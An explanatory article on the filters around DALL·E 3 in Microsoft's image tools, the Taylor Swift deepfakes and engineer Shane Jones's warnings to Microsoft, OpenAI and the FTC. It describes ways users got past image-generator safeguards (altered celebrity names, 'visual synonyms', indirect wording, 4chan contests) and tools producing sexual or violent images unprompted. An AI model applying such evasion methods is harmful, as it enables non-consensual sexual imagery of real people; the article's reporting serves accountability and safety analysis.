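# Microsoft's DALL·E 3 image tools: the Taylor Swift deepfakes and Shane Jones's warnings

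## The image tools and the filters around DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 is an OpenAI model, released in autumn 2023, that generates images from a written description, called a prompt. Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, built the model into its own consumer products and offered it to the public for free. In January 2024, reports linked sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift to one of those products, Microsoft Designer. In March, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board that the company's image generator was unsafe. Both controversies concern the filters meant to limit what users could generate. OpenAI described its filters in some detail and included test results, while Microsoft described its own only in outline.

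### How the tools developed

Microsoft opened Bing Image Creator, a web page that makes pictures from text, in a few markets in October 2022 and released it widely in English in March 2023. It ran on an earlier version of DALL·E. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the company's vice president for search and AI, said Microsoft had waited those five months to test the tool for harmful uses and to get a better model from OpenAI. According to Ribas, Microsoft was already blocking both prompts and images, half a year before DALL·E 3 arrived. He said this would sometimes block too much and that users could appeal.

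OpenAI announced DALL·E 3 on 20 September 2023, and Microsoft made it free to everyone on 3 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft integrates OpenAI’s DALL-E 3 into Bing for enhanced image creation* (2023). The rollout had begun a few days earlier, as an image on the website Know Your Meme is labelled with the name DALL·E 3 and the date 30 September. The Decoder (2023) dates the general release to ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers to 19 October. So for more than two weeks, the easiest way to use OpenAI's newest image model was through Microsoft, with just a free account.

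Microsoft said in its announcement, *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, that Image Creator had produced over a billion images since its launch. The older model must have made nearly all of them, because DALL·E 3 had been running for only a few days.

Microsoft has changed the names of its image tools several times. Microsoft Designer began as a separate app for making things like invitations and social media posts, which Microsoft announced in 2022 and opened as a free preview in April 2023. It gained DALL·E 3 in November 2023, as Neowin's *Microsoft makes another name change* reported. In the same month Microsoft renamed its chatbot, Bing Chat, as Copilot. In mid-January 2024 Bing Image Creator became "Image Creator from Designer", a change Verma (2024) reported on 16 January in *Bing Image Creator is now ‘Image Creator from Designer’*. By February, in a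 document on its approach to responsible AI, Microsoft (2024) was calling the tool Designer, "the former Bing Image Creator", while Jones calls it Copilot Designer in his letters. Microsoft has gone back to Bing Image Creator in its current terms of use.

As a result, "Designer" in an article from January 2024 can mean either the design app or the renamed web generator. Both were free and used DALL·E 3, but Microsoft's published descriptions don't show whether they had the same filters.

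### The safeguards in OpenAI's system card

On the day of the free release, OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an account of the model's risks, the tests OpenAI ran and the safeguards it added. According to the card, OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures, and some hate symbols, from the training data. It had done the same for DALL·E 2, but this time it lowered the threshold on the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied on narrower filters for particular categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery.

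OpenAI loosened its filters because the older, broader ones removed a disproportionate number of images of women. This happened partly because the available images sexualize women more and partly, OpenAI thought, because the filter itself had picked up a bias. A model trained on the remaining images produced women less readily. Looser filters gave OpenAI a larger training set and reduced that bias. They may also have made the model better able to produce material that later safeguards would have to catch, though OpenAI published no measurement of that tradeoff.

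OpenAI lists five further safeguards that operate when somebody asks for a picture. In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, GPT-4, which writes the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives. The first safeguard is that ChatGPT can refuse to write this prompt. The second is a set of prompt classifiers, models that flag user messages likely to break the rules. The third is blocklists of words and names, which OpenAI compiled from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the behaviour of early users.

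The fourth safeguard is prompt transformation. ChatGPT rewrites the request, mainly to add detail that improves the picture, but it also removes the names of public figures and makes branded objects generic. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un on a beach became one for "a political leader" on a beach. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this stealth moderation, because a user whose request breaks a rule may get a harmless picture instead of a refusal. The last safeguard is the output classifiers, which inspect the finished image and can withhold it.

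Only some of these safeguards come with the model. Filtering the training data changes the model, so any company that uses DALL·E 3 benefits. Refusals and prompt rewriting need ChatGPT or another language model doing the same job. OpenAI described the prompt classifiers as reading messages between ChatGPT and its users, although a company could attach similar ones to a plain text box. Blocklists and output classifiers can run anywhere if someone installs them.

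OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early user trial that were highly likely to produce a public figure and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, including its output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest, a little over a third, produced pictures without one. ChatGPT therefore made more than half of the refusals. Without ChatGPT, later layers would have caught some of the prompts it refused, but the test did not measure how many.

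OpenAI recruited outside testers for red teaming (trying to make a system produce harmful results), and they used the model through both ChatGPT and the developers' programming interface. OpenAI noted that the safeguards differed between the two and that its published examples reflect ChatGPT. None of the card's figures come from tests of a Microsoft product.

### How the classifier for sexual images works

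OpenAI gave the most detail on its output classifier for what it calls "racy" content, meaning images that could contain nudity or sexual material. The classifier has two parts. The first is CLIP, an existing OpenAI model that turns an image into numbers representing its contents. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged during training. The second is a small model that takes those numbers and returns a safety score.

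A small model of this kind needs many labelled pictures, and labelling them accurately was the hard part. OpenAI first ran prompts through an automatic text checker and gave each picture the label of its prompt, safe or unsafe. But a suspicious prompt often produces a harmless picture, so the classifier was learning from wrong labels. OpenAI then rescored the pictures with a Microsoft image-checking service. The service's yes-or-no results proved unreliable, so OpenAI used the service's confidence scores instead, and staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose the cutoff.

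To teach the classifier to detect pictures that were harmless except for one small area, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures, cut a region covering a fifth of each, and filled the hole with a racy picture. On its own, this set would have taught the classifier to detect pasted patches, so OpenAI made a matching set with harmless patches, leaving only the content of the patch to distinguish the two. In use, the classifier also scores three overlapping or adjoining crops of an oblong image, instead of only its centre, and keeps the worst score.

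OpenAI reported results on three test sets after each step. The alpha set is named after the early user trial, and hard64 has 64 offensive images, many with only a small offensive area. On the third set, eval1, OpenAI also measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless images that the classifier flags.

| Stage of development | Detected, alpha | Detected, hard64 | Detected, eval1 | False alarms, eval1 |
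|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.5% | 1.6% | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 89.8% | 37.5% | 87.4% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 88.2% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 92.5% | 64.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops per image | 93.9% | 78.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |

The classifier improved greatly, particularly on hard64, where the first version caught 1 of 64 images and the last caught 50. But if 1,000 sexual images like those in the alpha set reached the last version, about 61 would still get through this one layer. On images like those in eval1, it would miss about 119 of every 1,000 sexual images and wrongly withhold about 104 of every 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would miss fewer sexual images but withhold more harmless ones.

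How many sexual images finally reach users depends on how many the earlier layers let the model make, and OpenAI published no combined figure. It also depends on persistence. Somebody who makes ten such images, each with a 6.1% chance of slipping past, has about a 47% chance of getting at least one. (The sum treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true of someone rewording the same request.)

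The card also contains a much more comforting number. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures, mostly of women, in response to innocent requests. OpenAI added a remedy: when the classifier flags an image, the system submits the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the model away from sexual content while it draws. With this in place, the rate of unsolicited racy or borderline racy images fell to 0.7%. (The identical figure for public figures comes from a separate test.)

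OpenAI measured the 0.7% rate on an adversarial set of prompts, picked or written because they were likely to produce sexual images, so it is not the share of all DALL·E 3 images that are sexual. Most everyday prompts, such as those for landscapes or logos, carry far less risk, so the rate across all use could be much lower. The test did not include people who set out to make sexual images, and their success rate could be much higher. OpenAI also relied on classifiers to score the images. If the scoring classifier missed the same kinds of sexual images as the filter, it would have undercounted them.

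### What Microsoft put around the model

When the investigative group Bellingcat asked about harmful pictures from Bing in October 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3". This is the clearest public statement of which company was responsible for which safeguards, so nobody can assume that OpenAI's own mitigations, or its 93.9% figure, applied to Bing.

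One of the two protections named in Microsoft's announcement of the free release was a content moderation system that removed harmful images and aimed to avoid nudity, violence, hate speech and illegal activity. The February 2024 document adds that Microsoft had designed prompt classifiers and content filters for its Copilot chatbot, and that the language model behind Copilot might fill out an ambiguous prompt. This last feature resembles OpenAI's prompt transformation, but Microsoft presented it as a way to give users the picture they wanted and did not claim that it removed names. People could also skip the chatbot and type directly into the Image Creator page, which The Decoder noted had no integration with ChatGPT. Microsoft's 2024 help page *What is Image Creator?* confirms that the tool blocked prompts automatically and that repeated violations could lead to suspension.

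Microsoft published no detection or false-alarm rates for any of this. Its *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, a post of 13 February 2024 about Copilot and Designer, mentions only "several types of content filters". The company also sells a moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* says it plays a role in Bing's chatbot, but it is unclear whether the service also checked Image Creator's pictures.

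The other protection in the October announcement was Content Credentials, a signed record attached to an image that identifies it as AI-generated and gives the time and date of its creation. The record follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. The label that dates the DALL·E 3 rollout to 30 September comes from this record. Content Credentials help a viewer or an investigator establish where an image came from, but they don't stop anyone from making it, and they are lost when someone takes a screenshot.

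Outsiders worked out the rest by trial and error. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found that Bing gave two different error messages. One appeared as soon as the user submitted certain prompts, and seemed to depend on a fixed list of keywords, including "Hitler" and "Auschwitz". The other, a notice of unsafe image content, appeared only after the tool had started to draw, which is good evidence that the system checked images. The keyword list is an inference, but tests by the technology site 404 Media support it. Bing refused prompts naming Julius Caesar or Joseph Stalin but accepted Caligula, Nero and Genghis Khan. A system that judged how violent a person's history was would be unlikely to sort them this way.

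### Why word lists miss things

A blocklist checks a prompt for banned words, but there is nearly always another way to describe the same picture. A user can give the colour and shape of an object without naming it, or evoke a famous person through their job, clothes and surroundings. The image comes out much the same, even though no single word is objectionable. OpenAI's card calls such wording "visual synonyms" and concedes that they "point to a weakness of input classifiers" as well. A classifier that assesses the whole sentence does better than a list, but it still checks only the text, which may contain nothing objectionable. Only a check on the finished image can assess what the model produced.

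Lists can also block too much. After fake film posters with the Disney and Pixar logos spread online, Bing briefly banned the word "Disney" from prompts, which 404 Media compared to whack-a-mole. Within days of the DALL·E 3 launch, Microsoft had tightened its filters so far that the tool rejected a prompt for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots, and even refused prompts from its own "random" button, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's head of Windows and web products, responded on 11 October that the company was improving the moderation system.

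### Extremist images, October 2023

The tightening was a response to users of the message board 4chan, who in the first days of October were making racist and antisemitic pictures with Bing and organizing to spread them. 404 Media found a thread with instructions to add captions and post the results on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's politics board since 1 October that mentioned Image Creator's address. The watchdog group Media Matters later found that users had shared a link to the tool hundreds of times. Those posts drew over 100,000 replies, many including what appeared to be AI images.

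Bellingcat also compared Bing with three rival generators: Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. None of the four refused a prompt that placed a cartoon character in a Nazi setting, but Bing consistently drew more explicit Nazi symbols than its rivals, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out. Bing's blocklist refused the best-known names from the history of the Holocaust but often accepted less familiar ones.

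In a second test, the prompt described a violent scene without naming any group. Bing produced a recognizable Islamic State execution. The other three services muddled the scene, which made their images less offensive, so some of their apparent safety came from drawing less accurately. Because DALL·E 3 followed complicated instructions better, its users could more easily avoid a forbidden word by describing what they wanted indirectly. Bellingcat concluded that moderation had not kept pace with the model's abilities. The comparison used only a handful of prompts and gave no failure rates, so it cannot rank the four services overall, but it does show that Bing's filters let through material that Microsoft's policy banned.

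### Josh McDuffie's reports

The second public failure is better documented because the person who found it tried to report it. In October 2023, Josh McDuffie, a 30-year-old Canadian artist, discovered that an indirectly worded prompt made Bing Image Creator produce realistic pictures of people with gruesome wounds. Variations of the prompt produced similar pictures of women, ethnic minorities, celebrities and politicians. Microsoft had launched a bounty programme three days earlier that paid up to $15,000 for flaws in its AI-powered Bing, and McDuffie submitted the prompt. Two days later, Microsoft rejected it as not meeting its requirements for a security vulnerability. He resubmitted it with a different description, and Microsoft rejected it again.

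Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, told the story at the end of December in The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023). He had submitted the prompt himself and received the same rejection, then used Bing's form for problematic content and heard nothing for a week. The company engaged only after he called its head of communications. "In this instance there is more we could have done," it wrote on 27 November. On 5 December it said that the prompt had "used very specific language to bypass our system" and that it had improved its safeguards to catch similar ones. The original prompt stopped working, but with a few words changed, the tool still drew injured faces and necks, though somewhat less bloody. Fowler made one such image of Joe Biden as late as 26 December. The image check blocked some attempts and missed others.

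Fowler also tried the prompt on about half a dozen competing products, and all but one refused it. OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3 refused it too. Since Microsoft and OpenAI were offering the same model, the most likely explanation for the difference is the filtering around it. The test doesn't show which of OpenAI's layers made the difference; if Fowler used ChatGPT, the chatbot's refusal would have been enough. Jones later drew the same contrast, telling the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that people using ChatGPT would not get the same harmful outputs, even though he placed the "core issue" in OpenAI's model. Fowler asked in his column why Microsoft would not at least use OpenAI's guardrails, but Microsoft did not explain.

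## The Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread from fringe online communities to X, formerly Twitter, where one post received tens of millions of views. Journalists soon connected the images to Microsoft Designer. People in those communities used Designer to make pictures of this kind, but the published evidence does not show that the viral images came from it.

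### How the images spread

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a thread on 4chan, the message board whose users had made extremist pictures with Bing three months earlier. The first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). The Daily Mail reported that a website known for sexualized pictures of celebrities posted the Swift images on 15 January. They also circulated in a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women.

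The images spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January. According to ABC News' *Pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift emerged on social media*, the detection company Reality Defender found at least a couple of dozen different ones, and the most shared had a football theme. Many of Swift's fans reported the posts and flooded the relevant hashtags with ordinary clips of her performing. X suspended the account behind the best-known post on Thursday, but by then other users had copied the images, and new ones kept appearing.

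Over the weekend X blocked all searches for "Taylor Swift". As with a blocklist in an image generator, users could get round the block by altering the wording, in this case by misspelling her name or putting it in quotation marks, according to CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024). The block also hid her real work, which Fortune (2024) described as penalizing the victim. The South China Morning Post reported that X restored the searches on the evening of Monday 29 January, although Newsday found that "Taylor Swift AI" still seemed to be blocked.

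The New York Times's dates don't fit the other accounts. It reported that the images reached Telegram 11 days after the first 4chan image and X 12 days after it, which would be 17 and 18 January, almost a week before the post that went viral. These dates may refer to scattered first copies, though the article includes no explanation. In either case, the images appeared on 4chan first, then Telegram, then X, and 4chan users had been making them for more than two weeks before most people heard of them.

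### Why the view counts differ

NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported over 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours, before X suspended the account. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. The Taipei Times (2024) and others reported 47 million views for one image, a figure ABC News credits to The New York Times. Thalen's *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*, in the Daily Dot, gave the lowest count.

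None of these outlets explains the differences. The gap between 45 and 47 million probably arose because reporters checked a rising count at different times. This explains the lower figures less well, because NBC and Thalen both presented theirs as the count when X acted, and NBC's post was supposedly online for longer than The Verge's. NBC and Thalen may have used an old reading or looked at a different post.

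One post had tens of millions of views in less than a day, but the total audience is unknown. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, including repeat showings, so even an exact figure would not equal the number of people who saw it. The counts also leave out copies on other accounts and other platforms.

### Which tool made the images

404 Media first linked the images to Microsoft in a report on 25 January. Its reporters had seen "the exact same images" in the Telegram group a day before they spread widely on X, and found that the group used at least one free Microsoft image generator. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the passage. This is good evidence that the images passed through the group before they went viral, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone in the group made them or which program they were made with.

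404 Media then found more specific evidence, which Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports. The Telegram group recommended Designer to its members, who shared prompts for getting past Designer's protections. The 4chan thread where the Swift images appeared also included instructions for making explicit images with Designer. Before the images went viral, a member of the Telegram group had recommended a way of writing Swift's name that Designer's filter would not recognize.

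404 Media tested the same trick with an actress's name. Designer blocked the plain name but produced suggestive pictures of her when the reporters altered it slightly. So the loophole existed, and people in a particular group knew how to use it on Swift. But the pictures from the test weren't explicit, and the test doesn't prove that anyone used this method to make the Swift deepfakes.

Graphika's report, published in early February, widened the list of possible tools. The 4chan thread encouraged people to bypass the safeguards of several generators, including OpenAI's DALL·E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, so it doesn't show which one produced a given picture. It is also unclear whether "Designer" in press reports always meant the design app or sometimes the newly renamed Bing Image Creator.

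Technical analysis did little to identify the tool that made the images. Reality Defender was 90% confident that they came from a diffusion model, a type of AI that can make realistic pictures from a written prompt. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, but so are most of its rivals. NBC noticed that the images carried the watermark of a long-established site for fake celebrity nudes, which fits the Daily Mail's report that a celebrity site posted them on 15 January. The watermark shows a place where the images were published, but it doesn't identify the software used to make them.

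CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that OpenAI denied the images were made through ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface, the channels it ran itself. The denial leaves open whether someone used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft.

Microsoft neither confirmed nor clearly denied that Designer had been used to make the images. It first said, in a statement published by GeekWire, that it was "currently unclear where these images originated" and that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". According to Neowin, the company also told 404 Media that it had found no evidence that Designer made the images. In February it was still investigating. Microsoft was better placed than anyone to find out, since it ran the service and could suspend users for repeated violations, but it didn't say in its statements what it had checked, so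 outsiders can't judge how thorough its search was or how much its lack of evidence means.

The claim became firmer as other outlets retold the story. Platformer wrote that Designer "created the images", and CJR and Fortune both attributed the same finding to 404 Media. The headline of 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* also says this, but the article itself makes a weaker claim, that the images came from 4chan and a Telegram channel "where people were using Designer" to make images of celebrities.

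A Microsoft tool probably made at least some of the images, given the advice about Swift's name and the timing. This is an inference from what the groups were doing, and proof would require Microsoft's records, an original file with its Content Credentials intact, or a credible account from whoever made the pictures.

### The contest on 4chan

Graphika's main finding was that competition motivated the 4chan users, who for weeks had held daily contests to find wording that would get sexual images of famous women past the filters, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*. Successful users received compliments and requests to share their prompts. One user complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude, so the filters, or the model itself, sometimes kept users from getting the images they wanted.

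Many actresses, singers and politicians appeared on the forum more often than Swift. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said anyone could be targeted this way, "from global celebrities to school children". Swift's case stood out because the images reached a large audience on X and her fans rallied to her, help that most victims don't have.

López G. also argued that the contestants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle". If so, each phrase a company blocks gives them a new challenge. Events after Microsoft changed Designer give her argument some support. The known tricks stopped working, but 4chan users soon said they had found other ways around the filters, and the Telegram group carried on with other companies' tools. Anyone with a suitable home computer could also download an image model and run it without a company's filter.

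Restrictions can still help. Designer was free and needed no technical skill, so a filter that stops most casual users reduces the number of people who can make such images, even if a determined group gets through. Graphika's published findings don't include the number of attempts and successes before and after a fix, so they can't show how much any restriction achieved.

### Reactions from Microsoft and the White House

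Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the images with the NBC anchor Lester Holt in an interview excerpt that NBC released on Friday 26 January. He called the situation "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". He said Microsoft had a responsibility to put guardrails around the technology, and that technology companies and law enforcement needed to agree on norms. Holt did not ask about Designer in the excerpt, and GeekWire pointed out that Nadella might have been talking about deepfakes in general. Within days, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones said he had foreseen this kind of abuse.

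The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, also called the images "alarming" that Friday. She said that lax enforcement by social media companies affected women and girls most, and that Congress should legislate (Sink, 2024, *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*). She criticized the platforms that spread the images rather than the companies whose tools could make them, a distinction Congress later made too.

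### What the law now covers

When the images appeared, no US federal law prohibited sexual deepfakes, and Platformer counted only ten states with laws on deepfakes. The two most important measures since then have been federal.

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. For AI images, the offence applies only if a reasonable person could not tell the picture from a real one. The act does not criminalise making an image and keeping it private.

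The act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for this, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement. The 48-hour limit would not have prevented what happened to Swift. X took down the most-viewed post in under 20 hours, but by then it had been seen tens of millions of times.

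A bipartisan group of senators led by Dick Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act within days of the Swift images. The bill would let victims sue the people responsible (OECD, *AI-generated Taylor Swift deepfake porn prompts platform bans and US legislation*, 2024). The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. In January 2026 the Senate passed a new version and sent it to the House.

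| | Take It Down Act (in force) | DEFIANCE Act (as the Senate passed it, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes an image | Not liable for making it alone | Victim could sue if the maker intended to share it |
| Person who shares it | Commits a crime | Victim could sue |
| Platform | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No removal duty |
| Company supplying the generator | No specific duty | No specific duty |

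Neither measure sets a standard for the filters on an image generator. If a Microsoft tool did make the Swift images, they would apply to the user who posted the images and the platform that hosted them, but would place no specific duty on Microsoft as the tool's supplier. A victim could try to argue under the DEFIANCE Act that Microsoft knowingly produced an image, but the bill is aimed at individual wrongdoers.

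### The Grok cases

The problem has since grown. In August 2025, The Verge found that Grok Imagine, an image and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, would produce nude images of Swift even when the prompt didn't mention nudity (Hawkinson, 2025, *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*). X users had been asking Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs since at least May 2025. By late December this had become a trend, and the chatbot was posting the results publicly. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to one analysis of 24 hours in early January 2026. X announced restrictions on 14 January, but people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

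Grok could alter photographs of real people and publish the results on a social network with the same owner, so these cases are weak evidence of how well Microsoft's filters work. They show that sexual deepfakes were still easy to make with a major company's product two years after the Swift images. They have also led to litigation over the supplier's responsibility. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and California's attorney general is investigating whether the company broke state law.

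## Shane Jones's warnings and letters, December 2023 to March 2024

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead, had been at Microsoft for about six years when he began testing DALL·E 3 in late 2023. He had not helped build the image tool. His job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to The Durango Herald, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* noted that he was not on the company's AI team. He did the testing in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Most of what he wrote is in his letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), to which he attached his earlier letters and an internal post.

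In December 2023, Jones's complaint was about a single flaw that he said let users get past the filters. By March 2024, his main complaint was that the tool made harmful pictures for people who hadn't asked for them. Microsoft and OpenAI denied the first claim, and reporters have often treated that denial as an answer to both.

### The December reports and the deleted letter

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers about the flaw, and they asked him to log it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He did, and the person handling the case replied the same day that the team watched for cyber threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem he reported didn't seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. The case was then closed. Jones later gave the reply to GeekWire.

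The reply addressed who was responsible for the problem, but not whether the flaw existed. Microsoft's bounty programme had rejected Josh McDuffie's prompt in October on similar grounds. Both systems were meant to catch security intrusions, which don't include prompts that produce violent pictures.

Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. On the morning of 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn to OpenAI's board, whose meetings Microsoft attended as an observer. He asked the board to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately in OpenAI's own products and in its API for developers. He wrote that the flaw let users create "disturbing, violent images" and could still be exploited that morning. He did not describe the technique.

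Most of the letter was about the model itself. Jones argued that a company can't make a dangerous model safe by adding filters after training, especially filters that nobody has tested rigorously and that "rely on AI to monitor AI". He wanted OpenAI to review the whole process, starting with harmful material in the training data, and thought it would probably have to retrain the model. His claim about testing is too strong for OpenAI's sexual-image classifier, since the system card includes detailed results for it. Microsoft had published no results for its own filters.

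Jones told Microsoft about the letter as soon as he had posted it. Soon afterwards, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department, CELA (Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs), demanded that he delete it immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted the letter. He says that he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the next month but never received them, and that CELA would not speak to him directly. This is his account alone, but Microsoft did not dispute it in its statements to GeekWire, The Verge or the Associated Press.

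### The letter to lawmakers

On 30 January 2024, five days after 404 Media linked the Taylor Swift deepfakes to a Microsoft tool, Jones wrote to four officials from Washington, Microsoft's home state: Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson. He attached the letter he had deleted at CELA's demand less than seven weeks earlier, and GeekWire published it.

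Jones accused Microsoft of trying to silence him and said the company had known about the vulnerabilities and how people might abuse them. He asked the officials to look into image generators and the companies selling them. He also wanted the government to set up a system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with protection for employees who used it. In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. When GeekWire asked if he considered himself a whistleblower, he said yes.

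Microsoft told the press that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI also told the press that it had looked into the report as soon as it arrived and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Neither company published its tests.

### The internal post of 14 February

Two weeks later Jones posted on Senior Leader Connection, a Microsoft message channel, where he says the post got more than 70,000 views. He called on Microsoft to take Copilot Designer offline while it fixed the tool, and quoted Satya Nadella, who had told NBC "we have to act" on deepfakes.

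This time Jones gave prompts that his colleagues could try. Given only the words "car accident", the tool had drawn a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car, and several women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past. The prompt "pro choice" routinely produced images he called insensitive or alarming. When he asked for teenagers "playing assassins" with assault rifles, the tool produced photorealistic pictures of children with guns for as long as he kept asking.

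In the rifle prompt, unlike the other two, the user asks for exactly what appears. It shows a gap in what the filters prohibited or in how well they enforced it, while "car accident" shows the model adding something nobody requested. Jones also wrote that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood. If so, its image check could recognize gore but let through a child holding a realistic weapon.

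### The letter to Microsoft's board

On 6 March Jones sent two letters. One went to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, chaired by Penny Pritzker. It contained three requests and a link to an archive of more than 200 images from Copilot Designer that he found concerning.

Jones first asked for an independent investigation into whether CELA had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter. OpenAI's charter commits it to putting humanity ahead of other interests. Jones argued that Microsoft, which had its own commercial interests, had stopped an employee from warning the directors responsible for that commitment. He still didn't know whether Microsoft had passed the letter on. Microsoft had told GeekWire that one of its senior product leaders shared his feedback with OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff probably heard about the flaw, but it is unclear whether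 the board ever saw his request to withdraw the model.

The second request was for an independent investigation of management's decision to keep marketing AI products without disclosing their known safety risks to customers, including children.

In the letter, Jones also asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of problems with its AI. Employees could email the Office of Responsible AI at an address that reached five people. They got no tracking number or response date, and as far as Jones could tell, nobody monitored the inbox around the clock. Jones wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's own team. He contrasted this with Microsoft's handling of cybersecurity incidents, which he considered world class.

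Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team was getting more than 1,000 customer complaints a day and that he had heard it lacked the resources to investigate them all, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

### The letter to the FTC

Jones sent the second letter to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and also posted it on LinkedIn, CNN reported. Jones wrote that Microsoft was promoting Copilot Designer to consumers as safe for everyone, including children of any age, while knowing that it could add harmful content when given a harmless request. His main example was again "car accident". He also listed political bias, underage drinking and drug use, conspiracy theories, religion, and the misuse of trademarks and copyrights, but gave no prompts for them.

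According to the letter, Jones had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested that it at least add warnings to the product and change the rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft did neither and kept advertising Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device.", which it had used in a Super Bowl commercial.

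*Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (Higgins, 2024) described the letter as a complaint filed with the FTC, but Jones's requests were modest. He wanted the agency to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers who might recommend the tool for schoolwork, and to work with companies on disclosing risks more clearly. He did not ask Khan to penalize Microsoft or order the tool offline.

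### What the denials covered

The January denials were about the flaw Jones reported in December. He never published the technique and the companies never published their tests, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

Jones and the companies may have meant different things by "bypass". If every filter accepts a prompt and the result is a violent picture, a user would say that the prompt got past the filters. A security team might say that nothing was bypassed, because every check ran as designed. But Microsoft had earlier used the word more broadly, when it said that McDuffie's prompt, which worked through its wording alone, bypassed its system. The flaw may also have been gone by the time the companies tested it, although Jones wrote that it was still there on 14 December.

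None of this bears on the claim about ordinary prompts. Someone who types "car accident" isn't trying to bypass the filters, so testing one technique for bypassing them doesn't show what the tool draws for that person. Microsoft's March statements didn't address the pictures either. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told The Verge about the company's feedback tools and reporting channels, and said it had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft also told the Associated Press that it appreciated his testing. Engadget, still waiting for updated statements, repeated the January denials in its report on the March letters, where readers could easily mistake them for a reply to the "car accident" images.

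### What journalists reproduced

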